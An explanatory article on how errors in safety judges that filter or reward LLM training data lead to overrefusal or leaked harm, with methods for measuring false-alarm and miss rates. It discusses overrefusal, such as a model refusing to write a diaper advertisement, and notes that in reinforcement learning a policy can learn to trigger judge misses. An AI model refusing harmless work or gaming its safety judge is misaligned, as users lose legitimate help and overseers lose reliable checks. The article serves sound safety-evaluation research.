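# How errors in safety judges propagate into models trained on judge-filtered data

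## How a safety judge comes to shape a model's training data

A large language model learns its behaviour from examples, including web pages, model answers, comparisons between answers, and scores on its own attempts. Developers want to keep harmful material out of those examples or mark it as something to avoid, but there is too much text for people to read. So they leave much of the sorting to a safety judge, a classifier or prompted language model that labels a prompt or response as safe or harmful. Because these labels determine what the model trains on, some of the judge's mistakes can show up in the model's behaviour, either as overrefusal (refusing harmless requests) or as leaked harm (harmful behaviour learned from items the judge let through). Which of the two appears, and how strongly, depends largely on how the developer uses the labels.

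### What a judge reads and returns

Some safety judges are general-purpose language models that receive a written policy and a question in their prompt. Others are guard models, trained specifically to judge safety. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models that read either a user's latest request or an assistant's response, with the surrounding conversation as context. Each model returns a label (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a harm category. For responses, it also reports whether the assistant refused. A developer who needs a yes or a no must count "controversial" as either unsafe, which the Qwen Team calls strict mode, or safe, which it calls loose mode.

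A safety verdict can depend on whether it is about the prompt or the response. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions followed by a polite refusal is a harmful prompt with a harmless response. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that many safety datasets give the prompt and response a single label, and that annotators can confuse the two even when their instructions are clear.

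Behind the label there is usually a number. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) gives a common way to get it. The developer takes the guard's raw scores (logits) for the words "safe" and "unsafe" as its next output and computes

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(logit_safe − logit_unsafe)).

A difference of 2 between the logits gives a probability of about 0.88. An item with that score passes if the developer flags everything below 0.5, but is flagged if the threshold is 0.9. Raising the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

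### False alarms and misses

Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products should never be mixed, and a model produces three responses. Response A lists the dangerous combinations and advises opening a window. Response B gives the same warning, then explains how to use the fumes to hurt someone. Response C declines to answer. Only B is harmful, although C does not help the user.

A false alarm is harmless text that the judge flags as harmful. A would be a false alarm if the judge flagged it, perhaps because it mentions toxic gas. The false-alarm rate, α, is the fraction of harmless items that the judge flags. A miss is harmful text that the judge passes as safe. B would be a miss if the judge passed it, perhaps because it opens like a safety notice. The miss rate, β, is the fraction of harmful items that the judge passes.

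The older names "false positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous because two neighbouring literatures use them for opposite events. In work on guard models, a positive is a detection of harm, so *Shape it Up!* calls a harmful example that the guard labels safe a false negative. In work on reward verifiers, which are programs that check answers to mathematics or coding problems during training, a positive is an accepted answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such verifiers, defines a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the term the same way for faulty programs. A verifier's false positive therefore corresponds to a safety judge's miss, and its false negative to a false alarm. Copying a rate from one literature into the other without swapping the names reverses the apparent direction of the damage.

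Errors can also be random or systematic. Gupta and Joshi call an error random when, given the item's true status, it does not depend on anything else about the request or the response, and systematic when it depends on some property such as format or a keyword. For example, a judge that flags every mention of toxic gas makes a systematic error. Running the judge twice is a poor way to distinguish the two, because a judge with fixed settings can repeat all its mistakes exactly, whatever their pattern. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses "random" in a different sense, taken from measurement theory, for results that vary across repetitions of the same procedure.

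### One request, five uses of the verdict

The simplest way to use a judge is to run it over a stored collection and delete what it flags. The collection may be web text for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next word, or pairs of prompts and responses for supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the target response to each prompt more probable, whether that target is good or bad. If the judge misses a pair that is partly about hurting someone, the model trains on all of it, including that part. Wrongly flagging a harmless pair about cleaning products does less damage, because the model only learns a little less about cleaning products.

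In **rejection sampling**, the developer samples several responses to each prompt and fine-tunes only on those that the judge passes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a version used at OpenAI, in which a reasoning model answers prompts with the safety policy provided, and a judge that can also read the policy filters out the unsafe answers. (*Shape it Up!* uses "rejection sampling" for deleting flagged items from a customer's dataset, which is the previous use.) With several candidates per prompt, a false alarm can leave only a refusal to train on. Suppose the responses to a harmless request are a safe answer, an unsafe answer and a refusal. If the judge wrongly flags the safe answer and correctly flags the unsafe one, only the refusal is left, since it contains nothing harmful, and the model trains on it even though nobody intended to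 teach that refusal.

A developer can also keep a flagged request and replace the response with a refusal. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) did something close to this with web pages, turning each text with a harm score of 4 or 5 into a dialogue about refusing harmful requests. This is useful training when the flag is correct, but a false alarm directly trains the model to refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that SafeLM, the model from this project, refused to use a Shakespearean style for a trip to Japan and to design a diaper advertisement. These two cases do not establish that scoring errors were the cause, because a model can also overgeneralise from refusals that were all correct.

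**Ordering a preference pair.** Preference optimisation trains on two responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model so that the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Some developers instead use the pairs to train a reward model, which then scores new responses. If the judge's verdict decides which response is chosen, a false alarm on A can produce a pair with refusal C as chosen and A as rejected, so training discourages the good answer as well as encouraging the refusal. A miss on B can make B the chosen response, especially if a second criterion such as helpfulness breaks ties among responses the judge marked safe.

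**Giving a reward.** In reinforcement learning the model, now called the policy, writes its own responses during training, receives a number for each, and shifts towards the kind that scored well. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. Leaving out a tiny constant, the formula that Gupta and Joshi give for the resulting push, the advantage, is

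A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag. A correct judge gives A (the good answer), B (the harmful one) and C (the refusal) rewards of 1, 0 and 1, so their advantages are +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71. If the judge wrongly flags only A, the rewards become 0, 0 and 1, so the refusal gets +1.41 and the other two get −0.71. If it wrongly passes only B, all three rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If it makes both errors, the good answer gets −1.41 and the harmful one gets +0.71.

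Even the correct judge in this example rewards the refusal as highly as the good answer, which is why developers seldom want a reward for safety alone. In the Qwen Team's experiment, such a reward drove refusals above 95% on a mostly harmful test set. Yuan and colleagues multiply a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. If the good answer, A, has a helpfulness score of 0.9, the refusal, C, has 0.3, and both have a safety score of 1, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.3. But if the judge wrongly lowers A's safety score to 0.2, A's reward falls to 0.18 and the refusal again has the higher reward.

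How the judge's score is converted into a reward also matters. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained policies using two different rewards from the same judge. The first was 1 minus the judge's probability of harm, and the second was 1 whenever that probability fell below 0.5. If the judge assigns a harmful response a probability of 0.45, the response gets a reward of 0.55 under the first scheme and 1 under the second.

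In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new text in response to the judge, so a miss that was rare at the start can become common if the policy learns to trigger it. The other four uses do not have this feedback loop in the same form.

| Use of the verdict | Effect of a false alarm | Effect of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the item | A harmless item disappears, and the model sees less of that topic or style | A harmful item stays, and the model trains on all of it |
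| Rejection sampling | A good answer disappears; a blander one or a refusal may be all that is left | A harmful answer becomes an example to imitate |
| Replacing with a refusal | A harmless request gets a refusal as its target | A harmful answer remains where a refusal should be |
| Ordering a preference pair | A good answer can land on the rejected side, opposite a refusal | A harmful answer can land on the chosen side |
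| Giving a reward | A good answer earns little, and the policy writes fewer like it | A harmful answer earns a high reward, and the policy may write more like it |

### Two pipelines from their developers' reports

Real systems combine several of these uses, and which cells of the table apply depends on the details. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes its process in unusual detail. For fine-tuning, NVIDIA collected unsafe prompts from public datasets and balanced them with safe ones. It wrapped the unsafe prompts in instructions that produce suitable refusals, such as pointing to a helpline when the topic is self-harm, then filtered the responses with a content-safety classifier.

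NVIDIA used the same classifier step to build the preference data for its reward model. For a harmful prompt, the chosen response is safe and the rejected response is harmful text. The developers got this text either with jailbreak templates or by prompting a model directly and using the classifier to pick out the harmful outputs. For a safe prompt, the chosen response is an ordinary answer that the classifier has passed, and the rejected response is a refusal made from a template. Because refusals to safe prompts are always on the rejected side, a good answer that the classifier wrongly flags is dropped from the candidates, but no refusal is chosen in its place. This protection works only if the prompt is labeled correctly.

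Developers also reuse filtered data to train other models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used 4,000 safety examples from Nemotron 3 Nano for fine-tuning, so one classifier's errors may well have reached a second model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also uses a content-moderation classifier as the last filter on its safety responses.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers filtered sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining text. For fine-tuning, a model with the safety policy in its prompt wrote several candidate answers to each request, along with its reasoning. A language-model judge then discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. The second rule would exclude responses like C above, provided the judge recognises the request as harmless. Another model rewrote the remaining answers so that the reasoning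 no longer recited the policy.

In Beam's reinforcement learning stage, the judge labels each response as answering, refusing or pivoting (steering to something safer). A fixed rule turns this label into a pass or a fail. Refusing or pivoting passes if the request is marked harmful, and only answering passes if it is marked harmless. The training mix held five harmful tasks for every harmless one. For jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, the judge also received the undisguised request, which the developers report made it more accurate.

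Such a reward can be wrong because the judge misread the response or because someone mislabeled the request. Mislabeling is worse for that request. If a harmless request is labeled harmful, the judge fails every answer and passes every refusal, even if it reads each response correctly.

### When the rulebook is in dispute

Few people would disagree about responses A and B, but many real items are harder, and a disagreement with the judge on those items may not indicate an error. Oesterling and colleagues identify three reasons why annotators disagree about safety: they misunderstand the task or slip, the wording of the policy is ambiguous, or they hold different values. For example, a ban on "offensive language" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote such language. Only the first reason involves a labelling mistake. The other two can leave a policy dispute, in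 which two reasonable rulebooks lead to different labels for the same item.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applied five policies to the same 62 pairs of images, and the share of images judged unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which forbids even a couple's embrace. The policies at both ends are deliberately extreme, so the range overstates how much reasonable developers would disagree. But the Qwen Team found that commonly used benchmarks also differ considerably in what they label unsafe. On Aegis prompts, its 8-billion-parameter guard had an F1 score (a 0–100 measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught) of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the same guard scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

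Using experts does not necessarily remove the problem. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental health specialists disagreed about the safety of responses because they held different clinical philosophies, and averaging their scores does not resolve these differences.

A developer may also change its own policy. OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour depended on whether the user was seeking advice for wrongdoing. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues write, the company moved to "meaningful facilitation", which asks whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. A broad overview of how car thieves work is now allowed. Under the earlier policy the model would probably have refused to give one, so flagging that overview, once correct, is now a false alarm. Training data filtered before the change still reflects the old policy. A more accurate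 judge would not have prevented this, so the developer has to relabel the data.

*RePolicy* (2026) reports that WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard work with predefined harm categories, whereas DynaGuard and Granite Guardian accept a policy or criteria from the user. For either kind, the error rates α and β are defined only relative to a fixed policy. A developer who measures them on a benchmark with a different policy will count policy disagreements as judge errors.

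## Measuring a judge's errors on the data it will filter

Values of α and β taken from a guard model's published results may not hold for the data to be filtered, because the benchmark often doesn't resemble that data. *CourtGuard* (2026) checked labels from several safety benchmarks against one common policy and found some that had to change, often because the benchmarks define harm differently. A developer therefore needs to test the judge on a sample of the actual data, labeled by people under the developer's own policy.

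### Drawing and labeling the sample

The first step is to settle everything that can change a verdict: the policy, the threshold, the wording of the judge's prompt, and whether the judge reads the request, the response or both. For example, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked language models to choose option A to flag an item and option B to pass it. Merely swapping the two letters reversed the balance between false alarms and misses in 4 of 12 tests.

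Most items in a typical collection are harmless and easy to judge, so most labels in a simple random sample go to items where the judge makes few mistakes. It is better to group the data by the judge's score, label a larger share of the flagged and borderline items, and then correct for the uneven sampling. A developer who can afford only 2,000 labels for a million responses, for example, could use more of those labels on responses the judge is likely to get wrong.

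| Judge's verdict | Responses | Labeled | Found harmful | Weight per label | Estimated harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 500 | 300 | 40 | 12,000 |
| Passed, borderline score | 30,000 | 500 | 50 | 60 | 3,000 |
| Passed, clearly safe score | 950,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 950 | 950 |

Each labeled item's weight is the size of its group divided by the number of items labeled in that group. The judge missed an estimated 3,000 + 950 = 3,950 of the 15,950 harmful responses, so β is about 25%. It wrongly flagged 20,000 − 12,000 = 8,000 of the 984,050 harmless ones, so α is about 0.8%. Without the weights, the same labels would give a β of 15% and an α of 12%, because flagged items make up a quarter of the sample but only 2% of the collection.

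The scores used for grouping need not be accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the estimate is valid because the labeled items are a random sample from each group and each group is weighted in proportion to its size. Poor scores only make the estimate less precise.

Every item needs some chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest runs daily to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and a small constant added to the score keeps that chance above zero. A language model labels the sample, and the team estimates the model's error rates on a subsample drawn the same way. They avoid convenience samples when estimating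 these error rates because risky content may also be harder to label.

The clearly safe group should be checked too, even though people will read hundreds of responses and find almost nothing, because a judge can be confident and wrong. Hu compared each model's overall error rate with its error rate on the most confident half of its verdicts. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, so most of its mistakes were among the less certain verdicts. For OLMo-2-7B, the rate on the confident half was still 24.7%.

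A second judge can help find confident mistakes. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a judge based on DeepSeek agreed on 90.25% of 400 responses, but of the 62 that Llama Guard labeled unsafe, the other judge labeled 26 safe. The developer should sample such disagreements as a separate group, but still has to sample items on which the judges agree, since both may be wrong in the same way.

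### How many labels a rare harm needs

Because β is a fraction of the harmful items, its precision depends on how many harmful items the sample contains. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful. A random sample of 10,000 then contains about 10 harmful responses, and if the judge missed 2 of them, the estimate of β is 20%. A common way to put a range around such a fraction is the 95% Wilson interval. For an observed fraction p among n items, with z = 1.96, its two ends are

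[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.2 and n = 10, this comes to (0.392 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or 6% to 51%. After 10,000 labels, the developer still does not know whether the judge misses a small fraction of the harmful responses or half of them. Even if the judge had caught all 10, the interval would reach 28%. The same labels give a good estimate of α. If the judge flagged 100 of the 9,990 harmless responses, the interval is 0.8% to 1.2%.

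With 100 harmful responses and the same 20% miss rate, the interval for β narrows to between 13% and 29%. Narrowing it to about five percentage points on either side of the estimate takes roughly 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246 harmful responses. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, finding that many means labeling about 246,000 random items.

Grouping items by score reduces the labeling needed, according to simulations in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) of how platforms could estimate the share of violations they catch. But it can still be difficult to find enough violations. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a plan to label 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. The researchers still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations,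 and their intervals for the share caught remained wide.

Weighting also adds uncertainty that the formula above does not cover. In the table, one harmful response in a sample of 1,000 stands for 950 harmful responses in its group. The exact 95% interval for 1 in 1,000 runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%, or from 24 to about 5,300 harmful responses. Even if the other two groups' figures were exactly right, β could be anywhere from 20% to 41%. If the labeler got that one response wrong, the estimate drops from 25% to 20%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, similarly warns that with only fifteen draws from one of its groups, one mislabeled item with a weight above 300 could dominate an estimated error rate.

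Dobi and colleagues handle uneven weights by bootstrapping: they resample the labeled items many times and recalculate the estimate each time. They also check whether a few heavily weighted items dominate the result. Bootstrapping fails if the sample contains no harmful item from the clearly safe group, because every resample will also contain none. In that case an exact upper bound is safer. If 1,000 labels turn up no harmful items, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, or some 2,800 harmful responses in the example.

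### Breaking the rates down

A judge's overall error rate can be acceptable even when its error rate on a particular kind of text is high. Suppose α is 2% overall, and 5% of the harmless text is in one dialect. The judge could be flagging 20% of the harmless text in that dialect and about 1% of the rest. The developer should therefore report α and β separately by topic, language and style, each with its own interval.

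The breakdown also helps separate random errors from systematic ones. If errors are random, α and β should each be about the same for every topic and dialect. A difference too large to be chance points to a systematic error. With 40 subgroups, however, about two will fall outside their 95% intervals by chance, so a surprising subgroup needs to be checked on a fresh sample before anyone corrects for it.

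Dobi and colleagues can calculate rates for many subgroups from one sample because they record each item's attributes when they draw it. Small subgroups will often contain too few harmful items to estimate β. The developer can label more items from those subgroups or report that β is unknown for them. Published tests seldom provide the missing estimates. Hu's, for example, cover only English and don't separate results by dialect.

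### When the human label is wrong

The calculations so far treat the human labels as correct. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) shows that they can be wrong. Its automated evaluator disagreed with the first human label on 84 responses, apparently missing 74 harmful ones and raising 10 false alarms. Reviewers then relabeled all 84, seeing only the request and the response. They confirmed 58 of the misses and 8 of the false alarms, so 16 of the 74 apparent misses (22%) were mistakes in the first labels.

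In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard's developers attributed an even higher share of its apparent errors to wrong benchmark labels. Of 1,420 apparent errors on the report's English benchmarks, they attributed 51.5% to wrong labels, 45.6% to the guard and 2.9% to controversial items. For apparent misses alone, they attributed 77% to wrong labels. The developers have an interest in blaming the labels, and some of these cases may be policy disputes.

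Both reviews re-examined only the items where the judge and the label disagreed. Such a review can lower the judge's error count by correcting wrong labels, but it can't raise the count, because it misses errors that the judge and the labeler both made. To avoid this, the developer should also relabel a random sample of the items where the judge and the label agreed. The labelers should not see the judge's verdict, and an expert or a majority vote can settle their disagreements.

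### Why accuracy and F1 hide the direction of error

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. If π is the base rate of harmful items, accuracy equals 1 − (1 − π)α − πβ. When 1% of a collection is harmful, a judge that passes everything is 99% accurate even though it filters out nothing. Test sets often avoid this problem by including equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, but accuracy then depends only on the sum of α and β. Swapping the two rates would therefore change what the filter does to the training data without changing the judge's accuracy on the test set.

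Hu tested general-purpose models and guards on about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, balanced in this way:

| Model | Accuracy | False-alarm rate, α | Miss rate, β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign content, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful content. A developer could tell from their accuracy that both are poor judges. Accuracy is less useful for comparing the other two models, which differ by less than one point even though gpt-5.4-mini missed more than twice as much harmful content as Qwen2.5-32B, and Qwen2.5-32B raised nearly twice as many false alarms as gpt-5.4-mini. A developer who replaces flagged responses with refusals would create many more mistaken refusals with Qwen2.5-32B and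 leave more harmful answers in place with gpt-5.4-mini.

F1 has a similar weakness. On a test set with 100 harmful items, a judge that misses 10 of them and raises 30 false alarms has an F1 of 82, and so does one that misses 25 and raises 8 false alarms. A developer therefore cannot recover α and β from a report that gives only one number. Wei and colleagues make the same point about content moderation, where reporting only summary figures can obscure whether a platform removes too much or too little.

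Publishing the raw counts is safest, because readers can then choose the right denominators. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the judge they had used to test a safety method for language models that accept speech. People labeled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 90.8% of them.

| Human label | Judge passed | Judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
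| Harmless | 271 | 43 |
| Harmful | 3 | 183 |

The false-alarm rate α is 43 / 314 = 13.7%, and the miss rate β is 3 / 186 = 1.6%. Lin and colleagues give the misses as 3 out of 500, but the denominator of β should include only the 186 harmful responses. If we treat the 500 responses as a simple random sample, the Wilson intervals are 10% to 18% for α and 0.6% to 4.6% for β, so the difference between the two rates is much too large to be due to chance.

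Lin and colleagues also read the 43 false alarms. In each one, the model had refused and then added harmless content, such as an explanation of the danger, advice on prevention or a legitimate alternative. The judge had apparently flagged these responses because of their topic. A developer who filtered training data with this judge would keep most bare refusals but lose many of the more useful ones, and the 90.8% agreement rate would not reveal the loss.

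### The same judge on different data

A judge's error rates on one dataset may not hold on another, even at the same threshold. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Llama Guard 3's F1 on English prompts ranges from 53.8 on ToxicChat to 99.5 on SimpleSafetyTests. Some of that range may come from differences in the share of harmful items, which affects F1 even when the error rates stay the same. A judge with an α of 5% and a β of 20% has an F1 of 86 when half the items are harmful and 58 when 5% are.

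The ranking of two guards can reverse from one benchmark to another, and the base rate cannot explain this because both guards judge the same items on each benchmark. ShieldGemma-9B beats WildGuard-7B on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, 82.1 to 72.1, but loses on HarmBench prompts, 60.6 to 98.9. The main type of error can also change between tests. ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items in Hu's tests, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. In *TRACE* (2026), which tests 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and final responses, the ShieldGemma models had much higher false-alarm rates than miss rates. A developer cannot infer from either result which error to expect on a new dataset.

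Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing just the style of a model's output could raise a judge's miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Developers often change the model that writes the candidate responses they filter. If the new model writes in a different style, error rates measured on the old model's responses may no longer apply.

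*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results. The audit used 6,642 human labels of four models' responses to harmful requests, some reworded by automated attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four established safety judges often did little better than guessing. On requests that had not been reworded, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for responses from Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for those from Gemma-27B.

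A different threshold would not have helped much. A judge's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, the AUROC of a judge called JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, so its scores barely separated the two classes.

These numbers don't measure error rates on ordinary data, because people labeled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. They rated 5,205 of those 6,642 responses harmless. This selection leaves out most of the easy refusals, which other judges would probably have passed correctly. It also leaves out every harmful response that StrongREJECT missed, so the audit cannot estimate StrongREJECT's β. The labelers counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not work, which other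 policies may not do. The audit does show that a judge can do well in its developers' validation and still fail on the hard cases that another judge flags.

Familiar test questions can also make a judge seem more accurate than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy was 85.3% on the full test set but 33.8% on prompts that did not come from public datasets.

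Together, these results favour measuring again whenever the source of the data changes, which in reinforcement learning happens continually.

### Recall when false alarms must be rare

Developers who filter mostly harmless data often need a very low α, since even a small α removes a lot of good text. They should measure β at the threshold they will use, because a judge that is more accurate than another at its default threshold can be much worse at a strict one.

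Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested this with a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to classify safety. The classifier either answered immediately or wrote out its reasoning first. Reasoning improved its accuracy. At the default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of harmful items but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. The researchers then raised the threshold so that the classifier flagged at most 1% of harmless items (α ≤ 1%). At that setting, it caught 13.8% of harmful items (1 − β) with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

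This happened because reasoning pushed the classifier's probabilities towards 0 or 1, even when the classifier was wrong. In one example, a user asked for a script for a one-minute video about making money with AI tools. The classifier at first gave this harmless request a 9% probability of being unsafe. As it wrote about scams and people who might be vulnerable to them, the probability rose to 99%. Raising the threshold enough to remove a false alarm like that would also remove many correct flags. Combining the scores from the two modes kept much of the advantage of each.

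Even the 13.8% is an average of very different results. At the same 1% limit, the reasoning version caught 27.3% of harmful items on ToxicChat and none on HarmBench or XSTest. A developer who plans to run a judge at a strict threshold therefore needs enough labels near that threshold, on the data the judge will filter, to tell whether it will catch some of the harmful items or none.

### Refusals that carry the safe label

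Some systematic errors begin in the guard's training data. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets widely used to train guards. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labeled "harmful".

The pattern arises because developers often get safe responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful responses from models without it, which tend to comply. Even if nearly all the labels are correct, the data contains few or no responses that include both a refusal and harmful material. A guard trained on it can therefore learn to use the wording of a refusal as a shortcut to the safe label. Feng and colleagues found signs of this shortcut in several guards, to very different degrees.

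More varied training data may weaken the association. The Aegis2 dataset adds 5,200 synthetic safe responses, including ones that do more than refuse: they explain possible harms, offer other help or try to steer the conversation somewhere safer.

The shortcut causes misses on responses that combine a refusal with other content. The judge that Lin and colleagues audited raised all its false alarms on responses of that general form. A developer cannot predict which error a new judge will make on them, so these responses should be a separate group in the sample, with enough human labels to estimate both α and β.

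## Calculating what the errors do to the filtered data

With estimates of α and β, a developer can calculate how much harmful text gets through the filter and how much harmless text the filter removes. Both amounts also depend on the base rate π, the share of harmful items before filtering, so the same judge can work well on one collection and badly on another.

### Contamination and the flagged pile

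Suppose a model has written 100,000 responses, of which 10% are harmful, and the judge has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%.

| | Judge passes | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 85,500 | 4,500 | 90,000 |
| Harmful | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 87,500 | 12,500 | 100,000 |

The contamination c, which is the harmful share of what the judge passed, is 2,000 / 87,500 = 2.3%. In the flagged pile, 4,500 of the 12,500 responses (36%) are harmless. Bayes' rule gives both figures for any judge:

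c = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)(1 − α))

harmless share of the flagged pile = (1 − π)α / ((1 − π)α + π(1 − β)).

α mainly affects the flagged pile, and β mainly affects the kept pile. If α rises from 5% to 20%, the harmless share of the flagged pile rises from 36% to 69%, but contamination rises only from 2.3% to 2.7%. If α stays at 5% and β falls from 20% to 10%, contamination halves to 1.2% and the flagged pile hardly changes.

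If only 1% of the responses are harmful, the same judge passes 200 harmful responses and 94,050 harmless ones, so c is 0.2%. It flags 800 harmful responses and 4,950 harmless ones, so 86% of the flagged responses are harmless. The judge's error rates are the same as before, but there are now more harmless responses to flag by mistake and fewer harmful ones to catch.

Deleting the flagged responses removes 5% of the harmless text in either case, which may not matter much. Replacing each one with a refusal is riskier. If the harmless responses were all answers to harmless requests, the 1% collection would contain about six mistaken refusals for every correct one. The trained model might still answer most harmless requests, because its training data would contain answers to 95% of them. The damage depends on whether the mistaken refusals cluster on particular kinds of request.

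A developer who has labeled samples from both piles can estimate c directly. In the earlier example of a million responses, an estimated 3,950 of the 980,000 that passed were harmful, so c was 0.4%. The formula helps predict how c will change when π changes, for instance when a different model writes the responses.

It is often easier to work with odds, the ratio of harmful to harmless items:

odds of harm after filtering = odds before filtering × β / (1 − α).

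In the main example, the odds start at 1 to 9, the multiplier is 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21, and the odds end at about 1 to 43. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the same rule for checkers in general and shows that the multipliers of several checks can be multiplied together if their errors are independent, given whether the item is good or bad. Two independent judges with these error rates would reduce contamination to 0.5%, but together they would flag almost 10% of the harmless text. A second judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the first would remove no additional text.

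The base rate also varies from prompt to prompt, which matters in rejection sampling. Suppose a jailbreak gets a harmful response 95% of the time and the judge's error rates are the same as on other prompts. By the formula, 80% of the responses that pass are harmful. A single response has a 24% chance of passing, but with eight samples, the chance that at least one passes is 89%. The prompt will therefore probably add a response to the training data, and that response will probably be harmful. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect in mathematics, where drawing many samples helps wrong solutions to very hard problems survive the filter.

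### The transition matrix and J

Research on learning from mislabeled data, or noisy-label theory, arranges the error rates in a noise transition matrix. Each entry is the probability that an item of a given true class receives a given label. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, use such a matrix for safety datasets. For the judge above it is:

| | Labeled safe | Labeled harmful |
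|---|---|---|
| Truly harmless | 1 − α = 0.95 | α = 0.05 |
| Truly harmful | β = 0.20 | 1 − β = 0.80 |

The determinant of this matrix is (1 − α)(1 − β) − αβ = 1 − α − β. This is the Youden index, J, and here it equals 0.75.

J is the share of a real difference in harm rates that shows up in the judge's flag rates. If a fraction h of the texts on some topic is harmful, the judge flags a fraction α + Jh of them. With α = 0.05 and J = 0.75, it flags 42.5% of the texts on a topic where half are harmful and 12.5% on a topic where a tenth are. The true difference is 40 percentage points, but the flag rates differ by only 30, which is 0.75 × 40. When J is 0, the verdicts carry no information about harm. When J is negative, the judge flags harmless text more often than harmful text. J also affects how fast a policy learns from noisy rewards. If J is not zero, a developer can invert the matrix to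 correct a training loss.

J depends only on the sum of α and β, as does accuracy on a balanced test set, so it cannot replace the two separate rates. Swapping the rates in the main example would leave J at 0.75, but contamination would fall from 2.3% to 0.7%, and the harmless share of the flagged pile would rise from 36% to 65%.

### Random and systematic errors

A single matrix fully describes the judge only if its errors are random, which is known in research on noisy labels as class-dependent or class-conditional noise. If the errors are systematic, the entries vary with the text x and the matrix becomes T(x). This is known as instance-dependent noise. If a judge always makes the same mistakes on the same texts, treating them as random is an approximation, but a reasonable one if the trained model can't learn to predict where they occur.

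The approximation matters a great deal when flagged responses are replaced with refusals. If the false alarms are spread evenly, 95 of every 100 harmless requests on any topic still have an answer, and a model that gives the most common kind of response will answer. But suppose 6% of the harmless responses are about household chemicals, and the judge flags 80% of those and 0.2% of the rest. Overall, α is still about 5%, but the training data contain four refusals for every answer to harmless requests about household chemicals, so the same model would refuse them.

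Human labeling errors are systematic too. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected three human labels for each of 50,000 small images and found that the transition matrix differed between images with different features.

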